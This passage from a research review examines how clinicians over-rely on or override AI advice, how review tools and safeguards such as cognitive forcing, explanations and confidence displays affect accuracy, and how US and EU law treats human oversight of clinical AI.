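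Tao and colleagues tested whether the specialists had adopted the chatbot's conclusions wholesale, which should have changed their notes. A classifier did little better than chance at telling which notes came from patients who had used the chatbot, with an F1 of 0.57. The two groups of notes also showed no significant differences in the five parts compared, which included diagnosis, tests and treatment.

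This is good evidence that the specialists did not copy the report wholesale, although the trial's design discouraged copying. They saw the report on the patient's phone so that they couldn't paste it into their notes. It is weaker evidence that they noticed the chatbot's errors, because the researchers planted no errors and did not measure how often specialists accepted a wrong suggestion. If, for example, the chatbot suggested a wrong diagnosis for 5 per cent of patients and the specialists accepted half of these, only 2.5 per cent of diagnoses would change, and a comparison of whole sets of notes could easily miss that. The specialists' notes contradicted the report in only 3 to 6 per cent of cases, and more than a quarter of the entries that the researchers wanted to compare were blank.

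Of the 111 specialists, 72 found the chatbot useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 named its preliminary diagnoses as one of its most valuable features.

In quiz tournaments run by Gor and colleagues, which covered 1,440 decisions, wrong AI answers misled teams in only 1.7 per cent of the cases where their first answer had been right. Teams that were wrong missed 3.9 per cent of their opportunities to adopt a right answer. Working with AI raised teams' accuracy from 42.8 to 81.7 per cent, which was higher than the 77.6 per cent they would have scored by always picking the better of their two AI teammates' answers.

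These players had several advantages over a physician reviewing a list of labels alone. They competed in teams, discussed each answer and enjoyed the work. They also saw answers from two AIs, so they could tell that at least one was wrong when the two disagreed. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up right answers more than 10 per cent of the time. The players also found out which answers had been correct, which reviewers of labels rarely do. Over the rounds they learned how reliable each AI was, and their rate of choosing the right one when the AIs disagreed rose from 27 to 75 per cent.

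The low rate also leaves out many decisions. In about half of the cases, the team had no answer or little confidence in it, and it adopted an AI's answer 96 per cent of the time. The AI was wrong in about a quarter of these cases. Accepting these wrong answers does not count as over-reliance, because the team had no right answer to give up.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports an even lower figure from a randomised trial, in which pathologists made their own answer worse by adopting a wrong one from the AI in 0.2 per cent of all observations. An accurate AI will produce a figure this low even if pathologists usually accept its errors, because it makes few of them.

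### Benefits on average

AI support can bring a large overall benefit even when experts sometimes over-rely on it. Sánchez reviews a Swedish screening trial with about 106,000 women, in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for those without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups. The radiologists with AI support must sometimes have accepted wrong output, but not often enough to cancel the gain.

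*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Physicians scored 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, while the model alone scored 92 per cent. The physicians would have done better if they had relied on the model much more.

Results since then are more favourable. *AI Consilium* (2026), which tests language models as a source of second opinions, cites a meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues in which clinicians using a language model did better on average than clinicians alone on several diagnostic measures. The size of the benefit varied with the model, the kind of case and the study design, and many of the studies were at risk of bias. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial in which two ways of working with AI improved physicians' diagnoses,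 but the physicians did no better than the AI alone.

A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies similarly found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone, according to the trade magazine Medical Economics. The magazine attributes this partly to algorithm aversion, which it describes as strongest among highly trained experts. A single study can include both experts who override sound advice and experts who accept unsound advice, as the study of dermatologists did, and an average hides both.

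An older meta-analysis, which Rosbach and colleagues cite, found that wrong output from decision-support systems raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical decision by 26 per cent. The systems predated language models and were used in areas such as reading electrocardiograms and administering drugs.

### Why the rates differ

Much of the variation comes from what the researchers counted.

| Study | How often the AI was wrong | What the researchers counted | Result |
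|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 cases in 6, planted | Fall in right diagnoses across all six cases | 14 points |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 scans in 40, planted | Right answers when the AI was wrong | 20 to 46% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | About half, planted | Fall in right recommendations when the AI was wrong | 32 points (junior), 1 point (senior) |
| Chanda and colleagues | 1 answer in 8, real | Right answers given up, out of those that met wrong advice | 35% |
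| Rosbach and colleagues | Substantial errors on about half the images, real | Right answers given up, out of all assisted answers | 7% |
| Gor and colleagues | 4 answers in 10, real | Right answers given up, out of all right first answers | 1.7% |

How often the dermatologists were misled depends heavily on the denominator. They abandoned 17 right answers after the AI gave wrong advice. That is 35 per cent of the cases in which they were right and the AI was wrong, 3.3 per cent of all their right first answers, and 2.3 per cent of all decisions. They were misled only about twice as often as the quiz players by the measure used for that group, and a third as often as the pathologists by the measure used for theirs.

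When an AI makes more errors, people have more chances to be misled, which raises the share of all cases in which they accept a wrong answer. But frequent errors should also make people more suspicious, so they may accept a larger share of the errors from a good system than they would in an experiment where half of the advice is wrong. It is unclear how quickly this suspicion develops. In the emissions experiment, workers who began with three wrong figures in a row were no more likely to catch later errors than those who began with three right ones.

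Task difficulty explains some of the remaining variation. Senior residents could see that a risk estimate didn't fit the report, whereas junior residents often couldn't classify the case themselves. Planted errors can be easier or harder to detect than real ones, depending on who writes them. An experienced reader readily notices an estimate that is wrong by 50 percentage points but may miss a subtle flaw in a fluent diagnostic argument.

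The effort of checking matters too. A physician checking a diagnosis has to think through the case again, and a dermatologist checking CORA's answer had to read its sources. A physician checking a helmet label reads two lines of text. Checking a cancer stage is more like checking a diagnosis, because the evidence may be spread over hundreds of notes.

Most of these experiments also took place outside clinical work, which could have made experts more or less likely to accept wrong output. People may take less care when no patient can be harmed, or more care when they know that someone is scoring them. The Chinese and Swedish trials avoided this problem, but neither recorded what experts did each time the AI was wrong.

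### From diagnosis to labels

Some of these findings should apply to a physician who reviews a classifier's labels. Specialists do not reliably reject wrong output, even after training in how AI fails. They are more likely to accept an error that seems to have evidence behind it, and they catch slips more easily than misapplied definitions. Familiarity with the particular judgement helps them catch errors.

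The size of the effect is much less certain. A helmet note is short and the decisive words are usually easy to see, which should make errors easier to catch than in most of these experiments. But the reviewer's task is harder in other ways, because the label comes before the physician has formed an opinion, errors are rarer, feedback is scarce, and there may be hundreds of labels to review. The diagnosis trial had six cases, the emissions task ten tables and the pathology experiment 20 images, so none of them measured how attentive a reviewer is by the two-hundredth note.

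Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 notes and gets 50 wrong, and a physician working alone would have labelled 45 of those 50 correctly. If the physician accepts those 45 errors at the dermatologists' rate of 35 per cent, about 16 remain, along with the five the physician would have got wrong anyway. Review then reduces the errors from 50 to about 21.

That holds only if the physician changes none of the 950 correct labels. If they change 1 per cent of these, the number of wrong labels rises to about 31. If they change more than about 3 per cent, the labels are less accurate after the review than before.

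## Safeguards in the interface and the workflow

A safeguard that makes reviewers more suspicious may help them catch wrong labels, but it may also lead them to change right ones. Let p be the share of labels that are wrong. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the safeguard makes the final labels more accurate only if

p × (rise in the share of wrong labels corrected) > (1 − p) × (rise in the share of right labels changed)

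Suppose a safeguard raises the share of wrong labels that reviewers correct by 20 percentage points. If 5 per cent of the labels are wrong, the safeguard stops helping once it also leads reviewers to change about one more in every hundred right labels. If a third of the labels are wrong, it stops helping only when they change ten more in every hundred. Many experiments use an AI that is wrong a quarter or half of the time, so a safeguard that does well in them may do harm with a more accurate classifier.

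### Asking for the expert's answer first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes the person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis. In a review tool, the simplest version hides the classifier's label until the physician has chosen one. A physician who reads "helmet ns" and chooses "cannot determine" then has a reason to look again if the classifier's label is "helmet".

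In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three forms of cognitive forcing on 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replaced it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, but misidentified the main source of carbohydrate in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Under cognitive forcing, participants had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

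| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
| Found the main source when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the main source, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing led people to follow fewer wrong suggestions, but they were no more accurate overall. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that this is because forcing also reduced reliance on right suggestions. The totals imply that when the AI was right, the share of correct answers fell from about 72 to 67 per cent. At these rates, forcing would lower overall accuracy by almost 4 percentage points if the AI were wrong on only one question in 20. Participants also tended to do worse on questions the AI got wrong when they liked and trusted the system more,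 so a hospital that chooses a review tool based on staff preference may pick the wrong one.

Later tests have had mixed results. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities from images, then saw a language model's advice and answered again. The researchers tried adding a disclaimer to the advice, highlighting its uncertain parts, and leaving the answer implicit. These changes reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, which also requires people to accept good advice. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting the advice.

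*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatry. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from an AI's recommendations, particularly among people with little inclination for effortful thinking. Even without AI, making physicians reflect does not always help. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) found that a debiasing exercise did not improve physicians' accuracy on a simulated case, although the physicians believed it worked.

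Forming an independent answer first does not stop the AI from influencing experts either. In the study by Rosbach and colleagues, the pathology experts gave the AI's figure almost as much weight as the estimates they had made alone two weeks earlier, though they may have forgotten those estimates by then.

For a helmet study, the main drawback of these safeguards is the time they take. A physician who has to label all 10,000 notes before seeing the classifier's labels saves no time, because the classifier serves only as a second reader. Even a 30-second wait per note would add 83 hours.

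A milder option is to hold back part of the AI's answer. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. The AI suggested a solution with a full explanation, a partial explanation or none. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. *AI Watchdog* adds that they were more effective than no explanation but less effective than showing the complete solution.

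*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested advice that named treatments to consider or to avoid instead of recommending one. Advice on what to avoid changed participants' plans relatively little, whether it was good or bad, which limited both its benefit and its harm. Still, when it warned against good plans, the share of participants choosing them fell from 15.5 to 4.1 per cent.

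A review tool could similarly hold back the label, highlighting the words about the helmet and letting the physician choose. None of these experiments tested this design.

### Whose opinion comes first

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared having the AI analyse a case first with having the physician go first. Seventy US physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to collaborate. In one group, GPT-4 analysed each case first. In the other, the physicians wrote down their own diagnoses and next steps, pasted them into the chat with the case, and then kept or revised them. GPT-4 could also list where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, and briefly critique each diagnosis.

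Physicians who saw the AI's answers first averaged 85 per cent. Those who answered first averaged 82 per cent, up from 75 per cent before they saw the AI's answers. The 3-point difference between the groups was not significant (95 per cent interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. However, the AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that most directly affect a patient.

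An independent first answer therefore did not make these physicians more accurate. GPT-4 alone scored 87 per cent, so its influence was more likely to help them than to hurt them. Answering first might help an emergency physician who reads helmet notes better than the classifier does. The trial planted no errors, but it gives some idea of the harm AI advice can do. After physicians saw the AI's second opinion, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12.

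The physicians' answers also influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, GPT-4's analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases where it had seen them and 3 per cent where it had not. Instructing it to disregard them did not always work. An AI opinion that repeats the physician's is of little use as a check. Having a classifier label the whole collection before anyone reviews it avoids this problem, which arises when a physician types "no helmet here, right?" into a chat window.

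Among physicians who followed the instructions, cases took about 12 minutes when the physician answered first and 10.5 minutes when the AI did.

### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to let the reviewer judge the AI's reasoning instead of taking its answer on trust. In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this with a standard model and one they had deliberately biased. Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw the standard model's predictions with explanations, and fell by 11.3 points when they saw the biased model's predictions. Adding explanations did not undo the harm, even though they made the bias visible by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80 (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*).

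Other evidence on image explanations is also discouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent when they saw an AI's prediction. It rose to 88.5 per cent when the AI also highlighted parts of the image, but this further gain was not significant. *AI Consilium* cites a study in which written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

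Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute such results to how reviewers choose between doing the task alone, checking the AI's answer, and accepting it unchecked. Reviewers weigh the effort of each option against the benefit of being right, so an explanation helps only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. If reading the explanation takes as long as solving the problem, many people will skip it and accept the answer.

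Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people followed wrong advice equally often with and without an explanation. In harder mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance, especially when they were easier to understand. Paying more for correct answers also reduced it, whereas the small bonus in the emissions experiment did not. Mazes suit the theory well because following a route is much easier than finding one, but few medical explanations are as easy to verify.

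The format of the AI's output also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases each, with no AI or with GPT-4's output in one of three formats. The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's first choice. The ranges cover both correct and incorrect explanations.

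| Format | GPT-4's diagnosis right | GPT-4's diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked and justified | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranked list of five diagnoses produced the worst results. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list makes physicians less likely to consider diagnoses that aren't on it. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points above those without AI and 7.2 above those who saw a diagnosis with little explanation. Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to the radiologists being better able to spot flawed advice.

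The table supports that explanation only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the ranked list. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning agreed with about 30 per cent of the wrong diagnoses, which is no better than when they saw hardly any explanation. Their advantage came from accepting more of the right diagnoses, and partly from GPT-4 being more accurate in this format. Its diagnosis was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 per cent when it gave little explanation, while its first choice in the ranked list was right in 65 per cent. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but it was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of over-reliance, because some radiologists would have made the same mistake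 alone.

### Links to the source

By this reasoning, the most useful explanation of a label is often a link to the words it came from. Reading a highlighted phrase takes seconds, but finding it in a cancer patient's hundreds of notes can take a long time, so the link should help most with long records. It saves almost no time on a two-line helmet note, which the physician may as well read in full.

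A link makes it cheap to catch a label that the passage does not support. Other errors remain as hard to find as before:

- The passage may say what the label says but be unreliable. In one Libretto project, a pathology report gave two different stages, and a link to the wrong section would have seemed to confirm the wrong one.
- A label such as "cannot determine" depends on what the record leaves out, so there is no passage to link to. The reviewer has to read everything to check it.
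- The phrase may fit the label only under the wrong definition, as when the classifier counts "helmet fell off" as wearing a helmet.

Links could even make the first kind of error harder to catch if reviewers who used to look through the record now read only the highlighted phrase. The dermatologists who used CORA usually gave up a right answer if they thought a source supported the wrong one. A tool could reduce this risk by showing every mention of the cancer's stage, including those that contradict the label.

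Libretto has such links, but Sivaraman and colleagues did not measure how many wrong answers they helped clinicians catch.

### Showing confidence

A confidence display shows reviewers which labels to check most carefully. The best test of such a display is a second trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In it, 72 physicians with training in AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each case. The rating was the average of three assessments by language models from different families.

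Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.4 to 13.9. If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it averaged about 15 points in those cases. This is good evidence that a warning can help even physicians who already know that AI makes mistakes. But the score combines all six cases, so we cannot tell from it whether the traffic light also made physicians reject sound recommendations. We also cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure.

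A helmet classifier would be a harder test of the signal. Physicians had a strong reason to heed it when half of the recommendations were wrong. If only one label in 20 is wrong, most lights will be green, and a busy physician may stop reading the notes behind them. Other models may also spot a planted error more easily than one they would make themselves. If all four models misread "helmet ns", the light will be green even though the label is wrong.

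Simpler displays have done less well. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, one group saw a message with the AI's confidence whenever the AI was uncertain, and did not do significantly better than the group that saw only the explanation. The displayed confidence also needs to be well calibrated, which it often isn't.

A general warning takes almost no effort to add. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute told participants in a medical task either how often an AI was right or how often it was wrong, which is the same information. Emphasising the errors did more to limit the AI's influence on their decisions. A review tool could therefore show the physician "one in four 'helmet' labels is wrong" instead of "75 per cent precision". Because this warning does not identify the wrong labels, it may also make the physician doubt correct ones.

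### Letting the classifier abstain

When a classifier's confidence is below a threshold, it can leave the note unlabelled and pass it to an expert instead of showing its confidence. This is called abstention or deferral. It differs from the label "cannot determine", which means the note lacks the information. A classifier should be able to abstain on a note that clearly records whether the patient wore a helmet, but in unfamiliar wording.

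When a system abstains from uncertain cases, the expert spends time on the notes it is most likely to get wrong and reads them without a label to anchor on. Abstention therefore applies cognitive forcing only where errors are common. *AI Consilium* reports that methods that let a system abstain from uncertain decisions can make diagnosis from medical text more reliable. That result concerns the system's answers, not the reviewer's performance on the remaining cases.

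Sending low-confidence cases to an expert helps less if the model makes many of its errors with high confidence. Qwen3-4B, the model that sorted news articles, was wrong on 14 per cent of them. If it had passed the tenth it was least confident about to an expert, it would still have been wrong on about 10 per cent of the rest. A lower confidence threshold gives the expert less work but leaves more errors unseen, and choosing the threshold requires a labelled random sample.

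A more ambitious approach takes the expert's weaknesses into account. Everett and colleagues describe a 2020 project on detecting breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, in which researchers trained a model to do best where pathologists were weakest and to learn when to defer to them. A classifier like this could label a difficult note itself, instead of deferring, if the expert would probably get it wrong too. Training one requires an engineer and many examples of the expert's own decisions, so few specialists could set one up.

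### Planting known errors

None of these measures shows whether a particular reviewer is paying attention. One way to find out is to plant wrong labels among the real ones and count how many the reviewer corrects. Suppose a physician corrects 14 of 20 planted errors (70 per cent) and 35 real ones. There were then probably about 50 real errors, so about 15 remain. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted errors, the true correction rate could be anywhere from 46 to 88 per cent, which would leave between 5 and 41 real errors.

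Planted errors have to resemble real ones. If they all give the label "helmet" to notes that say "w/o helmet", the physician will catch nearly every one and appear more reliable than they are. The best source is the classifier's own mistakes on the held-out test sample, since experts have already agreed on the right labels for those notes. The tool should also include notes from that sample that the classifier labelled correctly, to measure how often the physician changes a correct label. Afterwards, the software has to remove all the planted labels from the data.

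The mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues shows how much planted errors can reveal. According to Sánchez, the first ten suggestions were always right, so that radiologists would trust the system before any wrong ones appeared. But the study used the errors to measure radiologists, not to keep them alert. Reviewers who know that some labels are planted might read more carefully, or they might start to suspect labels that are right.

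### Making corrections easy

A tool can give each label its own key and preselect no answer, so that correcting a label takes no more effort than accepting it. Any request for a reason can be optional or come later.

The emissions experiment suggests that making corrections easier would increase unjustified corrections as well as justified ones, because the extra effort there discouraged both. With a good classifier, the unjustified corrections could outweigh the justified ones. A tool could ask for confirmation only when the physician overrules a label with very high confidence, but that would make the classifier's confident errors, which are the hardest to find, harder to correct. Requiring equal effort to accept or correct a label is probably the better default, combined with planted notes to measure how often the physician changes correct labels.

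### Reviewing 10,000 helmet notes

The choice of which notes to review may matter more than any feature of the screen. Suppose a physician has 10,000 notes with a classifier's labels, and the following assumptions hold:

- The classifier has labelled 500 notes wrongly (5 per cent).
- A third of these errors are in the least confident tenth, roughly as in the test of Qwen3-4B.
- Each note takes one minute.
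- The physician corrects 60 per cent of the wrong labels they see and changes 1 per cent of the right ones, close to the rates in the earlier example of 1,000 notes.
- The random sample consists of 300 of the other 9,000 notes. The tool hides their labels until the physician has answered, and the physician looks again at every disagreement. For simplicity, this finds every error in the sample and adds none.

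| Notes reviewed | Hours | Wrong labels corrected | Right labels made wrong | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| All 10,000 | 167 | 300 | 95 | 295 |
| Least confident 10% | 17 | 100 | 8 | 408 |
| Least confident 10% plus 300 random | 22 | 111 | 8 | 397 |

A full review takes more than four working weeks and still leaves 295 errors. It also gives up most of the time the classifier was supposed to save. Those savings can be large. Sivaraman and colleagues cite an estimate that a language model extracted information from pathology reports over 30 times faster than manual review. Reviewing only the least confident tenth of the classifier's predictions brings nearly half the benefit of a full review in a tenth of the time.

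That depends on how well confidence predicts errors. In Meijer's test on discharge summaries, the least confident tenth contained only about 13 per cent of the errors. At that rate, about 470 errors would remain after the same 17 hours.

Cognitive forcing is also more useful on the least confident notes. Suppose it raises the share of wrong labels the physician corrects from 60 to 80 per cent, but also raises the share of correct labels they change from 1 to 2 per cent. If the physician reviewed every note, it would leave 290 errors instead of 295, which is hardly worth the extra time. If they reviewed only the least confident tenth, where one label in six is wrong, it would leave 383 instead of 408.

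Checking the random sample of 300 notes removes only 11 errors, but it lets the physician estimate the error rate among the 9,000 notes that the classifier labelled with more confidence. The estimate is 3.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 1.9 to 6.5 per cent, or roughly 160 to 560 errors in the 8,700 notes that nobody has read.

The sample can also reveal a mistake that the physician can fix everywhere at once. Suppose a third of the confident errors, or 111, come from "helmet ns". The sample has a 98 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If the physician then adds a sentence about "ns" to the prompt, and it fixes these errors without causing others, about 290 errors remain, roughly as many as after a full review. This takes 22 hours, plus the time to test the new prompt on fresh notes.

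## Institutional and legal safeguards

A physician who notices a wrong label may still leave it uncorrected because they lack time, someone else makes the decision, or they fear blame. Whether the argument's fifth premise holds, that the expert is free to overrule the classifier, depends more on the hospital and the law than on the tool or the expert.

### Time and authority

Properly reviewing 10,000 helmet notes takes a physician 167 hours, or about a minute each. If the hospital sets aside only 20 hours, the physician can review 1,200 notes properly or spend about seven seconds on each of the 10,000. The second option looks better in the records because every label has a reviewer's name beside it.

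Reviewers also need authority over the system itself, beyond correcting individual labels. A research assistant who can change a label but not the prompt may have to correct the same "helmet ns" error repeatedly. A nurse may be allowed to dismiss a self-harm alert but have no way to reduce the number of false alerts or switch off a classifier that is clearly malfunctioning.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who overrule AI

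In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) reported for Axios that overruling an AI may make a doctor more likely to lose a malpractice suit. The main study behind the article appeared in NEJM AI in June 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two invented lawsuits, one over a brain bleed that a radiologist had missed and the other over a missed chest abnormality in a patient who later died (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025).

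The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions of the story. One did not mention AI. In the other four, the radiologist had help from an AI, which either found the abnormality or missed it, and some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong. The table shows results for the brain bleed.

| Version of the story | Participants who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
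| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, error rate given | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |

In the chest case, 79 per cent sided with the patient when the AI had found the abnormality. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, says people had more sympathy for radiologists who contradicted the AI if they knew it made mistakes.

The error rate in the table's third row is the share of the AI's negative results that are wrong, which lawyers call the elusion rate. A hospital can estimate it by checking a random sample of the notes its classifier rejects. Because lawyers use the same measure, the estimate might also help the hospital's staff in court.

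These results give doctors a reason to go along with an AI that raises an alarm. In the earlier example of a self-harm classifier, 490 of 680 alerts were false, so a nurse who dismissed an alert at random would be right 72 per cent of the time. But nobody sues over a correct dismissal, and the nurse could avoid blame by referring all 680 patients, which would defeat the purpose of having someone review the alerts. Bernstein similarly worries that radiologists may order unnecessary scans to protect themselves.

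The study does not show that doctors who overrule AI face more lawsuits overall, because every doctor in it had made a harmful mistake. Participants also judged invented cases, whereas most real malpractice claims are settled. There are few legal precedents on AI.

The same team later tested whether the order of work affects how people judge liability. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the experiment, which appeared in Nature Health in March 2026. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who dismissed an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. Nearly 75 per cent of participants found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the warning, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had read it both before and after. The news site AJMC (2026) cautions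 that a second reading may not help a doctor when the AI misses the abnormality.

Asking experts for their own answer before showing them the AI's does not reliably improve accuracy, but it may make it safer for them to disagree with the AI. If a review tool stored the physician's label before showing the classifier's, the record would be evidence that the physician had read the case independently.

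### Green's case against oversight rules

Bettelheim also cites Johns Hopkins University researchers, who noted that people consistently view physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers argue that too much responsibility shifts to the human operator because that person seems to be in control. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients.

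Ben Green makes a broader argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a survey of 41 such policies. It has four steps:

1. Policymakers allow governments to use algorithms on condition that a person oversees them, and assume that people can do so effectively.
2. The evidence suggests that people cannot.
3. The requirement therefore leaves the algorithm's flaws in place while making it seem safe, which legitimises flawed systems.
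4. When something goes wrong, the frontline overseer takes the blame, and the vendor and the agency avoid it.

The first step still describes much policy. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) finds the same condition in the White House's recent AI framework and in emerging state laws.

The second step is too strong as a general claim, because the senior radiology residents and the quiz teams seldom accepted wrong output. The junior residents often did, however, and a rule that merely requires a person does not distinguish between such groups, which is enough to support Green's argument.

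Whether the third step holds depends on what would happen without the rule. If an agency would otherwise have used the algorithm with no reviewer, a reviewer who catches even 60 per cent of its errors is an improvement. But if the agency adopted a bad algorithm because it was promised a reviewer, the rule has done harm. If a hospital would not approve a classifier at its measured accuracy with nobody checking the labels, it needs evidence that the reviewer catches enough errors.

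The Johns Hopkins work supports the fourth step. The mock trials support it less strongly because participants could assign blame only to the radiologist, not to the vendor or the hospital. The step also applies less clearly to classifiers that experts build themselves. A physician who wrote a careless definition of "no helmet" is fairly responsible for the result, but the hospital is responsible for allowing seven seconds per note.

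Green's proposal allows for the objection that better training and tools could make oversight work, but it puts the burden of proof on the institution. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its form of oversight works, and the public would have to review and approve the plan. This procedure would be excessive for a helmet study. For a self-harm alert, a hospital could collect some of the evidence with little effort by mixing cases with known errors into the real ones.

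### The FDA's exemption for decision support

US law exempts some software for clinicians from regulation as a medical device, partly on the assumption that a clinician can check its advice. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the US Food and Drug Administration interprets the exemption. The guidance is not binding, but the four criteria come from a statute, and software has to meet all of them:

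1. It does not process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart traces.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

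The FDA says in its discussion of the fourth criterion that automation bias increases in urgent situations because people have no time to consider other information. Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision therefore fails that criterion, however well it explains its advice. The software can still be legal, but it is a device under FDA oversight.

The law firm Cooley objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that physicians make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA supports its concern with a single article from 2004. Newer evidence on urgency is mixed. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, a countdown made experts rely more on the AI but did not make them switch from a right answer to a wrong one more often. Extra scrutiny of urgent software still seems sensible, because clinicians with no time to check its output cannot catch its errors. A bigger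 practical problem is that the FDA does not define "time-critical", as the law firm Covington points out. The FDA's examples include software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings, so the term covers more than emergencies.

For less urgent software, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the purpose, intended patients, required inputs, method and validation results. The output should also show what is known and unknown about the particular patient. In one FDA example, a program trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. It is not urgent, but it fails the fourth criterion because it does not adequately disclose its inputs, how independent its validation data were, or which variables influenced its recommendations.

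The criterion requires only that clinicians be able to review the basis of a recommendation, so a tool can qualify for the exemption without any evidence that its users catch its mistakes. The dermatologists who used CORA could read its sources, but when it was wrong, they still abandoned a third of their correct answers.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias. Article 14, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers of high-risk systems to supply them in a form that enables overseers to understand the system's limits, detect malfunctions and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training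 and authority, and to support them.

These duties address the fifth premise more directly than the FDA guidance does, though neither article sets a minimum time per case. The awareness duty is the weakest. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A provider cannot control a hospital's staffing, for example. Awareness also has limited effect, since wrong recommendations lowered the scores even of the AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial.

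The duties for high-risk systems have not started yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, credit and emergency triage of patients.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, including medical devices.

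If a system in the first group is on the market before its date, the duties apply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they are modified.

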